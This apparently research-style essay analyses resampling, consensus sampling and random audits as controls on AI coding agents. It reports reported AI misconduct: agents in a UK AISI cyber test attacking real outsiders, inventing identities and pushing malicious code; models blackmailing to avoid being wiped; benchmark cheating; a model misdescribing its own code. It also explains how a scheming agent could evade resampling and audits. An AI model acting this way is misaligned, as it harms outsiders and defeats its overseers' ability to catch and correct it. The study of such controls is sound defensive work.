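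Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that it is better to stop resampling early, even with honest models. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, counting a correct program as a gain of 1 and a faulty program that passed as a loss. Even when computing was treated as free, the best limit on the number of tries was often five or fewer. For some weak models, it was zero when the loss from a faulty program was larger than the gain from a correct one. A task that needs many tries is usually hard, so a program that passes after many tries is more likely to be faulty.

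*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gives a small example. A model called Ornith attempted 72 programming tasks, and 54 of its first answers passed the public tests, but 17 of those failed fuller tests run later. On further attempts at the remaining tasks, 15 answers passed the public tests, and 8 of them were faulty. For another model, Gemma, the answers that passed were no less reliable on later attempts, with 9 of 49 faulty at first and 2 of 13 later.

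The danger of unlimited retries was known from research on image recognition. Some systems protect themselves against doctored pictures by adding random noise before classifying them. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who submits the same picture many times. They called the problem the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A classifier that labels the picture correctly with probability *r* on each try gets it right *N* times in a row with probability *r<sup>N</sup>*. If *r* = 0.9, it withstands ten tries only 35% of the time. Using the same noise every time prevents this attack, because the same picture then always gets the same label.

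In their experiments, a defence that took a vote over 100 noisy copies of each picture became less accurate under repeated attempts when the noise was random than when it was fixed. But fixing the noise weakened another defence, DiffPure, against a strong attack. The random version classified 88% of pictures correctly and the fixed version 67%, although alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%.

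Later research mostly supports the warning. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that testing a random defence only once underestimates the risk from resubmission. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that the accuracy under attack of defences like DiffPure fell below 17.19% once they counted resubmission and corrected errors in earlier tests. A majority vote over several noisy copies restored some protection, but they then designed an attack that beat the vote too. Two recent defences, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *ADS-C* (2026), use fixed responses so that an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

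Evidence also supports the claim that randomness hinders evaluators. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), an attack drove most fixed defences to nearly 0% robustness, while random ones still scored over 60%. According to the paper, randomness obstructed the attack's search, so the test missed many weaknesses.

By contrast, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best random classifier resists gaming better than the best fixed one. This fits the inspection games, where random visits left the violator worse off. But being caught ended those games, whereas Lucas and colleagues assume that an attacker can fail without penalty and try again. A company that quietly redraws after every flag gives its coding agent the same advantage, even if the agent doesn't know about it, because a policy of always attacking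 will succeed through repetition alone.

A fixed check would solve only part of the company's problem. It would give the same verdict on an identical draft, but sampled drafts differ, and one may contain the flaw in a form the check misses. Stopping after a flag works whether or not the check is fixed.

### Comparing several models

A planned attack that appears in every sample from one model may be very unlikely to appear in samples from another. Results on honest errors give some reason to hope so. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time.

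*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. The procedure needs several models and a way to compute how likely each is to produce any given output. It doesn't need a definition of harm or a check that recognises it, which helps because some vulnerabilities and hidden messages are provably hard to detect by inspecting the output.

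The company first chooses *s*, the number of the *k* models it thinks are safe, without having to know which ones they are. In each round, the procedure picks one of the *k* models at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If it accepts nothing within *R* rounds, it abstains and returns no output.

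Suppose a company has three models, two of them safe. The unsafe model has a 90% chance of writing a particular flawed login change, and each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance. If the company picked a model at random and used its draft, the flaw would go live about 30% of the time. Under consensus sampling, the flawed draft still comes up in about 30% of rounds, but the procedure accepts it only about three times in a million. That acceptance rate is the average of the two smallest probabilities (one in a million) divided by the average of all three (about 0.3). The flaw therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through in each round, and at most a five-in-a-million chance over five rounds.

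The general guarantee is that the risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models. It holds for any prompt and any set of outputs considered unsafe, whatever the remaining models do. Unlike a single replacement, it therefore covers an AI that attacks every time, provided that enough of the other models would almost never produce the same attack. If all the models would sabotage the login code in the same way, they would agree and the procedure would let the flaw through. Models that share training data or a developer may well have the same hidden aims, and Kalai and colleagues offer no way to verify that *s* of them are safe.

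Safe models must also often give substantial probability to the same outputs. This overlap runs from 0, when two models never produce the same output, to 1, when their probabilities are identical. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, each round has at least a 10% chance of accepting an output. The procedure then has at most a 35% chance of abstaining after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. But the extra ten rounds raise the limit on risk from ten times that of the safe models to twenty times.

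Overlap may be far smaller for long text or code. Two honest programmers asked for the same login change would almost never write identical code, and Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The method might abstain almost every time on free-form code, so it is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as whether to approve a change.

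Kalai and colleagues tested the procedure on images. One of three sources invisibly encoded a fictitious credit card number in every picture it made. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling released none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because both safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source also put all its probability on its own picture, which made that picture easy to reject.

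The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. With three rounds, a rogue model can leak at most two bits of secret information per response, but over 5,000 responses it could leak 10,000 bits, more than enough for a list of passwords. A sabotage plan spread over many harmless-looking changes raises the same difficulty. Kalai and colleagues leave the study of agents that act over many steps to future work.

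*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that unsafe models can make it abstain more by colluding to give safe responses very low probabilities. It proposes a version that always returns a response. If no draft passes within *R* rounds, this version picks one of the rejected drafts according to the probabilities the models gave them. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments.

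The new procedure's guarantee is weakest where the models overlap least. Suppose each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a draft. After ten rounds, the original procedure abstains 99% of the time, while the new one returns a rejected draft 99% of the time. The paper's limit on risk includes the chance that this fallback draft is unsafe, multiplied by the chance of having to use it. In this example, that product becomes negligible only after thousands of rounds, and each additional round raises the rest of the limit. An AI that attacks every time would benefit from this, as it would from redrawing until something passes, because in both cases the company has given up the option of using nothing.

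## Do models repeat a harmful act when the same situation is run again?

Some of the best evidence on the recurrence rate *p* in current models comes from a security incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents attempted one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

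The harmful act recurred in 9 of 43 runs (21%), a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. An act that recurs at this rate is closer to an opportunistic attack than to a premeditated one, so resampling should help.

But the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so misconduct in one run made misconduct more likely in later ones. AISI also used two different networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. The true rate may have been well above 21% in some set-ups and well below it in others.

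The rate also depends on what counts as the same act. The count of nine covers runs with any action outside the test's limits. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the rate for the attack on the software project alone may be closer to one run in 43.

Leftovers like these accounts could also be a problem for the software company. When it discards a suspicious change and restores the original files, it also has to remove anything the coding agent stored elsewhere, such as a note in a shared folder. Otherwise the agent starts its next draft in a different, possibly worse, situation.

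### Starting again and resuming midway

AISI's agents began each of those 43 runs at the start of the task. A company that resamples a suspicious action usually restarts the agent just before it, when the agent may already have settled on a plan. The action can recur much more often from that point than from the start.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) took the worst of the nine runs, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, and tested whether it would do so again. In long tasks, an agent's history is too long to keep in full, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers resumed the run from a summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with another AI simulating the internet, and gave Mythos 5 up to 50 turns to continue.

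They also edited the summary, first removing wording that described real people as simulated, then adding up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 87%, which is still far above 21%.

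Mythos 5 could interpret the clarifications correctly. When the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer instead of letting it work, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An extra section that told it not to attack did change its behaviour, though it still carried on with the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

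In a separate test, the same researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The next table compares these results. The last column uses the formula *d*(1 − *p*) with a detection rate of 60%. Its figures are upper limits wherever *p* varies between situations.

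| Where the run started | What counted as the act | Rate for Mythos 5 | Most harm one unchecked replacement would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the task | Any act outside the test's limits | 21% (9 of 43) | 47% |
| Just before the harmful step, with the target described as real and unrelated | Continuing the attack or preparing to | 100% (25 of 25) | 0% |
| At the same point, with an added order not to attack | Continuing the attack or preparing to | 12% (3 of 25) | 53% |
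| After a summary of failed attempts, in 100 scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% | 24% |

The rows count different acts, so the starting point alone doesn't explain the gap between 21% and 100%. Still, the second row most closely matches a company that resamples a late action, and resampling had no effect there. Changing what the agent saw helped much more.

The summary also led other models to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested each of ten models with it 225 times, varying the number of clarifications, and the models continued the attack in 42% of all runs. If Mythos 5 continued it every time, the other nine did so in about 36% of their runs on average. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, both often continued the attack, although GPT-5.5 had never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs of the 100 scenarios and Mythos 5.1 had tried only once in 300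 runs. Some of the difference is because preparing an attack counted as continuing it. But the other models had inherited the plan from Mythos 5's notes and hadn't thought of it themselves.

That weakens one of the hopes behind comparing several models, that different models would rarely produce the same attack. If the software company passes a suspicious task to a second model, it should include the original request but leave out the first model's notes.

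A single harmless draft can also mislead. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, an unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into outside accounts, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped by luck. An agent that repeats a harmful act in 80% of reruns will produce a harmless second draft one time in five, and the company could easily mistake the harmful first draft for a fluke.

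When a run is restarted from the middle, added evidence can sometimes make the model less likely to repeat the harmful act. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

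The company would therefore do better to restart a suspicious task from the original request than from the last step. That lowers *p* to the fresh-start rate, though not to zero, but it discards all the work done so far. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### Where a plan takes hold

The company could save some of that work if it knew how far back to go. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) looked for the steps in a model's written reasoning that change its final action. In its fictional scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to wipe the assistant is having an affair.

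For each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before a given sentence and had the model write the rest again, 100 times per sentence. The sentence's idea had mattered if blackmail became much less common in the new versions that left it out.

Models often returned to a deleted idea a few sentences later, which made the idea's effect look smaller than it was. Macar and colleagues therefore redrew the text wherever the idea reappeared, and called the number of redraws needed to remove it the idea's resilience. They then measured each idea's effect using only the versions in which it never returned.

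Statements about survival, such as one that the model must prevent the wipe, disappeared after roughly one to four redraws. Removing them hardly changed what the model did. The KL divergence between outcomes with and without them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For an act with a 50% chance, a value of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly justification after the fact.

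This helps explain why redrawing a late action can fail. If the company redraws from a point after the coding agent has written its plan, the plan remains in its reasoning. Redrawing from just before the plan removes it, but the agent may well write it again, so one redraw may not be enough.

A model may also become committed to a choice gradually. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 chains of reasoning in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they pasted the opening sentences of each chain under the same question without the hint, and had the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the rise was usually gradual. If this carries over to agents, a company that keeps the first half of an agent's reasoning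 and resamples the rest may also keep part of the agent's inclination to attack, even when nothing in that half looks suspicious.

Something similar happened with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn of the 25 resumed attacks. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence didn't justify the change. An AI judge concluded that in 18 of the 25 runs, what the model saw during the attack counted against any link between the maintainer and the test, and that it counted in favour of a link in only one run.

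Macar and colleagues also used extra samples to change the model's behaviour. They had the model write several next sentences, kept one that expressed doubt, an ethical concern or an alternative, and let the model continue from there. For some kinds of sentence, this eliminated blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or took from other models had little effect on what the model finally did.

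A company could do the same with its coding agent by continuing from a draft that questions the plan, instead of picking a draft at random. It would need access to the agent's reasoning and a budget for many samples. Macar and colleagues consider their method currently too expensive for live monitoring. They also tested it on models from 2025, which were much weaker than Mythos 5, and mainly in scenarios where the model could threaten to expose someone's secrets.

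### What an average rate can hide

Most published figures on misconduct are averages over many situations. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, listed a cheating rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

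An average cheating rate of about 4% could mean that Fable 5.2 cheats about 4% of the time in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and almost never in the others. If a check detected 60% of cheats and each flagged attempt were replaced once, without checking the replacement, the average would fall from 4.1% to 1.7% in the first case. In the second case it would stay at about 4%, because the replacement would also be a cheat.

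Repeated runs can show whether the risk of cheating is the same in every scenario or concentrated in one. With five runs of each scenario and a 4.1% risk everywhere, cheating would typically appear in four or five different scenarios, usually once in each. If one scenario were responsible, all five of its runs would contain a cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but publishing a separate rate for each of the 25 scenarios would reveal little about the tasks.

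Other tests suggest that cheating does cluster. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on a different benchmark that was still in development. The model cheated roughly 10% of the time on average, but most of that came from two environments, and the rate was about 0% in almost every environment. Ghosh's repeat trial with Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits this pattern. If the ten cheats in the second run had fallen on the 20 tasks at random, the chance of hitting all six tasks on which the model cheated in the first run would have been about 0.5%.

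Even in situations where harmful acts cluster, a model may not repeat them on every run. In one environment built as a trap, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time when the prompt didn't mention testing. At that rate, one unchecked replacement would still remove 40% of the harm. The results are tentative, according to peralice, who also nearly undercounted the cheating. Some runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked honest at first because the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

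The same doubt applies to Mythos 5's 60% attack rate across 100 scenarios. AISI ran each scenario five times. If the rate were 60% in every scenario, the model would, on average, attack in all five runs of about eight scenarios. If it always attacked in 60 scenarios and never in the other 40, it would attack in all five runs of those 60, and redrawing would be useless.

A rate measured in one test may also be a poor guide to the rate in another. In AISI's scenarios, Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. When Anthropic tested the same two models on recreations of recent incidents, they took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The recreations included a task that could not be solved within the permitted limits. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were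 simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figure to real use.

These tests partly measure opportunity. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back in AISI's scenarios, they mainly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, such as failing to create an account. Their attack rates could therefore rise if the attack became easier. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring.

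How reassuring these results are depends on why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why later models improved. Anthropic gives some evidence that changes in training have reduced biased reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models simply recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models considered this much more often. If recognition is the reason, *p* could be higher in real use than in any of these measurements.

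### Models fixed on a task and schemers

Nobody has shown that any of these models is a schemer. Mythos 5 did deceive people, but it did so to finish the challenge AISI had set. It invented identities, and when someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues think its skewed reasoning most likely came from a drive to complete tasks, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents. An earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases.

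The replays show that a current model can stick to a harmful plan every time the situation is rerun, even without a hidden aim, but they are weaker evidence of how a schemer would behave. A model fixed on its task tends to misbehave when it gets stuck, which is why impossible challenges lead to so much cheating. A schemer would act when it expected to get away with it, and might never misbehave on a frustrating test. Ordering Mythos 5 not to attack worked in 22 of 25 samples, but such an order would give a schemer no reason to stop.

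A schemer could also have a low average attack rate. If it attacked every time in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others, its overall rate would be 0.1%. That is well below the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, which is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Resampling from the same starting point would prevent none of the schemer's attacks, because every new sample would also be an attack.

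A scheming model might instead attack in only one run out of 20 whenever it had an opportunity, so that a flagged draft would look like an accident when the company drew more samples. The company would then struggle to prove that the attack was deliberate. But it could usually prevent the harm without that proof by replacing the flagged draft, because 95% of replacements would be clean.

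## How many outputs must be audited at random?

An agent that attacks every time it meets a certain kind of opening defeats resampling, but each attack gives auditors another chance to catch the agent. Suppose the software company's auditors review randomly chosen changes after the changes have gone live. They select a particular harmful change with probability *a* and, if they select it, recognise the harm with probability *d*. They therefore catch the change with probability *ad* and miss it with probability 1 − *ad*.

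If the draws and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the auditors miss all of *n* harmful changes with probability (1 − *ad*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *ad*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With an audit rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%, the auditors have a 0.5% chance (*ad*) of catching a single harmful change. Their chance of catching at least one is about 5% when there are ten harmful changes and reaches 50% when there are 139.

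| Audit rate *a* | Detection rate *d* | Chance of catching a single act | Acts needed for an even chance of a catch | Acts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

Doubling the chance that reviewers recognise harm helps as much as doubling the number of changes audited, because only the product of the two rates matters.

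The number of audits the company needs depends on how common harmful changes are, and hardly at all on how many changes the agent makes. If a share *h* of changes is harmful and an audit detects a harmful change with probability *d*, the company needs about 3/(*hd*) audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one. With one harmful change in 1,000 and a detection rate of 50%, it needs about 6,000 audits. At 50 audits a day, or 1% of the company's 5,000 daily changes, that would take 120 days, and the agent would make about 600 harmful changes in that time. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the auditors would also raise about 120 false alarms, compared with an average of three real catches.

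By the same arithmetic, after 6,000 audits that found nothing, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 1,000 is harmful, which still allows nearly five harmful changes a day.

As with resampling, these figures are too optimistic if reviewers keep making the same mistake. If they always recognise half of the possible attacks and never the other half, and the agent sticks to one kind of attack, the chance of catching it after 139 harmful changes is 38% instead of 50%, and can never exceed 50%.

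### Small repeated harms and single decisive ones

When *ad* is 0.5%, an agent that keeps attacking until the auditors catch it will make 200 harmful changes on average, counting the one they catch. That may be acceptable if each change does little damage and an engineer can reverse it. Suppose the agent saves effort by deleting slow tests. Once an auditor notices one deletion, the company can search the agent's earlier work for others and restore the tests, which can undo much of the damage the auditors missed.

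Now suppose the agent sends the customer database to an outsider once. The auditors have a 0.5% chance of catching this, and even if they do, the data has gone. Auditing every change the next morning would tell the company more about what happened but wouldn't protect the customers. Reviewing changes before release could protect them, but reviewing a random 1% would stop only 0.5% of such acts. If an act is irreversible, the company has to check every instance beforehand or deny the agent the access it would need.

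Many attacks fall between these cases because they cause harm only after a delay. A flaw in the login code does no damage until someone exploits it. If that happens a week later, an audit the next day comes in time, but one at the end of the month doesn't.

### When the risk of a catch deters

Audits may also persuade the agent not to attack. Suppose it gains *G* from a harmful act if nobody catches it, loses *L* if somebody does, and gets 0 from staying honest. The act is then worth (1 − *ad*)*G* − *adL* on average. This is negative, and the risk deters a calculating agent, when

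*ad* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *L* = 9*G*, the threshold is 10%. With reviewers who recognise half of harmful changes, the company would have to audit more than 20% of its changes, or over 1,000 a day. With the same reviewers and an audit rate of 1%, *L* would have to be more than 199 times *G*. If reviewers recognise fewer than one harmful change in ten, even auditing everything won't deter an agent that stands to lose 9*G*. Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of *ad*, which may be far from the true figure.

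The formula assumes that an agent forfeits its gain when the auditors catch it. If the act is irreversible, the agent may keep the gain and still suffer the penalty, which raises the threshold to *G*/*L*. For a penalty of 9*G* the threshold rises only slightly, to about 11%, but a penalty no larger than the gain would not deter the agent at any audit rate. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) uses this version to model Chilean market vendors who sell a protected fish during a ban. In the simplest case, a vendor sells if she thinks the chance of an inspection is no greater than the value of the sale divided by the fine.

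Repetition doesn't change the threshold if each act pays off separately and the company withdraws the agent the first time it is caught, because each new act carries the same gain, risk and possible loss as the one before. But if a plan pays off only when every step goes unnoticed, each step adds risk without adding gain. With *L* = 9*G* and *ad* = 0.5%, such a plan stops being worthwhile once it needs 22 steps. An audit rate of 1% is far too low to deter a single act at those stakes, but it would deter a plan that long.

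### What an AI could lose

Being withdrawn or retrained may be a penalty for the coding agent, which has no money, job or freedom to lose. The size of that penalty depends on what the agent expects to happen if it stays honest.

Suppose the agent would lose future opportunities worth 9*G* if it were withdrawn, but a newer model may replace it before it can use them. Only the opportunities it would otherwise have had count as a loss, so the threshold rises with the agent's estimate of the chance of replacement, as the table shows.

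| Chance of replacement anyway | Expected loss if caught | Threshold for *ad* | Audit rate needed at *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9*G* | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 4.5*G* | 18% | 36% |
| 80% | 1.8*G* | 36% | 71% |
| 90% | 0.9*G* | 53% | impossible |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | impossible |

If the agent thinks it is 90% likely to be replaced, auditing every change will not deter it, because the reviewers would still miss half of its attacks. Companies replace their models often, so this may be common. An agent that is told its retirement date will also know when it has nothing left to lose by being caught.

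The agent could still lose a lot if it cares what happens after it is replaced. If it expects its successor to share its aims, an attack that alerts the company could also ruin the successor's chances of achieving them. An agent that cares only about its present task, or only about its own actions, has no such reason to hold back.

The company can't easily raise *L*, because it doesn't know what a scheming agent wants. The company has more control over *G*. If the agent has access to a single test server instead of the whole production system, it gains less from a successful attack, so a lower audit rate may be enough.

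### Auditing riskier outputs more often

The riskiest targets should get the most checks, as with the airport patrols. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to set different audit rates for different claims.

In their model, a principal, such as a benefits agency, pays each applicant according to the type the applicant claims to be. Types are ordered from the lowest payment to the highest, and only the applicant knows their true type. The principal announces an audit probability for each claim and must keep to these probabilities, like the inspector who published the odds in the two-period game. An audit costs a fixed amount and always exposes a false claim. The penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment for that claim. If applicants could respond in several ways, the principal plans for the response that is worst for the principal.

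Someone who falsely claims type *k* gets the payment for *k* minus the audit probability times the penalty. This doesn't depend on the person's true type, so all potential liars agree on which lie is best. Applicants whose honest payment is less than the best lie is worth will lie, and the rest will tell the truth. To make every lie worth about the same amount *u*, the principal sets the audit probability for each claim at

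(payment − *u*) / penalty,

and doesn't audit claims that pay less than *u*. A higher payment therefore brings more audits unless the penalty rises with it.

The main result of Das and colleagues is a fast method for finding rates of this kind that bring the principal arbitrarily close to the best possible outcome. One of their examples shows that an exact optimum may not exist. Half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and a false claim to 2 carries a penalty of 4. An applicant entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4*p* by lying, where *p* is the audit probability for the higher claim, so lying is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 these applicants do equally well either way, so in the worst case they all lie, and the principal's payoff is 0.25. Just above 1/4 they are all honest, and the payoff jumps to nearly 1.875. No rate above 1/4 is optimal, because a slightly lower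 one that is still above 1/4 would give the principal a higher payoff.

A budget that is too small can therefore achieve almost nothing. In this example, if the principal can afford to audit only a quarter of the applicants or fewer, it is an equilibrium under any policy for everyone to claim the higher payment. Enforcing honesty isn't always worth the money, even when the budget is large enough. In simulations by Das and colleagues where most applicants were of the highest type, the principal did better by letting everyone claim to be of that type than by paying for the audits needed to keep them honest.

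The software company could use this approach for access requests. Suppose the coding agent can ask for basic, extended or full access, which are worth 1, 3 and 6 to an agent with hidden aims, and that such an agent would lose 10 if caught. The company then has to audit just over 20% of requests for extended access and just over 50% of requests for full access, so that the agent gains nothing by asking for either when it needs only basic access. If a day's 5,000 tasks include 400 requests for extended access and 100 for full access, the company needs about 130 audits. Auditing 50% of all tasks would take 2,500.

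If the reviewers recognise only half of the false requests, the audit rates double to 40% and 100%, and the total rises to about 260. If they recognise fewer than half, even auditing every request for full access would not deter a false one. Das and colleagues assume perfect detection and leave noisy or partial checks to future work.

In their model, the lowest claims also need no audits, because nobody gains by falsely claiming the smallest payment. A coding agent might still do harm with basic access, so the company should keep auditing some of the tasks done with it. The company would also have to guess how much an agent with unknown aims values each level of access.

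In another model, the principal can discourage lying through the size of each payment. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) describes an agency that hands out something divisible, such as pollution permits, and can audit only a fixed number of applicants. In the best scheme, anyone who asks for less than a cutoff gets the cutoff amount without an audit. Larger requests go into a pool for random audits, and the chance of an audit rises with the size of the request. An honest applicant in the pool gets the full request if audited and less otherwise, while a liar who is audited gets nothing.

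Every lie has the same average value in this scheme, so an applicant who would get twice the cutoff without an audit must have a 50% chance of being audited, and an applicant who would get ten times the cutoff must have a 90% chance. The software company could copy this by granting full access only after an audit and narrower access otherwise. An agent would then gain less from an unchecked request, but an honest agent would sometimes have less access than it needs.

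Risk weighting can also go wrong if auditors mistake paperwork for risk. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* describes checklist audits of public purchasing in Chile. Auctions involve more steps than direct contracts, so auditors checked them more and found more violations. This may discourage officials from using auctions, even though they are better regulated. If the software company judged its agent by the number of faults per audit, it could teach the agent to document less.

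### Drivers, fish vendors and officials

Field experiments show how people respond to different kinds of audit. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a trial of drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, where such checks had been very rare. The trial covered 183 police stations, 123 of which ran checkpoints (J-PAL, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*). Some stations always used the site that the local police chief thought best. Others picked one of the chief's top three sites at random each night. The number of checkpoint nights per week also varied at random from one to three.

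Across all the stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to the rotating checkpoints alone, but the text gives reductions of 29% and 30% for those. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

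The drivers seem to have learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The more often police checked a fixed site, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night, but they saw no such fall at rotating sites. Rotation also moved some of the danger to the daytime, when accidents rose by nearly 10% in areas with rotating checkpoints, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier.

Duflo and colleagues also used the results to simulate other campaigns. If drivers had no experience of checkpoints, the best campaign put 35% of the checkpoints on the most popular road and ran for longer than the real one. If drivers knew from experience how such campaigns worked, the best campaign lasted only 21 days and put 75% of the checkpoints on that road, so that drivers would quickly learn that a crackdown had begun. Spreading checks widely is therefore not always best, even against people who adapt.

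The Chilean trial by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak took place in September 2015, when selling hake, an overfished species, was illegal. It covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets. Inspectors visited 83 of them, 39 on a regular schedule and 44 on unpredictable days, and could fine vendors $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent people posing as customers to find out who was still selling hake.

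Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with circuits with no visits. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two reductions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). Vendors who were visited on a predictable timetable often kept selling at the markets and on the days that inspectors skipped. This last finding isn't experimental, because the inspectors chose which markets and days to skip.

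More frequent visits didn't help. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7, though this gap could have been chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute it to vendors learning from each visit how inspectors worked. Some vendors hid fresh hake in coolers, and others put it on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, which inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits used one of these tricks. In the formula, *a* had gone up and *d* had gone down.

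Even an audit that is certain to happen may leave most of a problem in place. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction that the government would definitely audit their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers measured theft independently of these audits by digging samples from the finished roads and estimating what each road had really cost.

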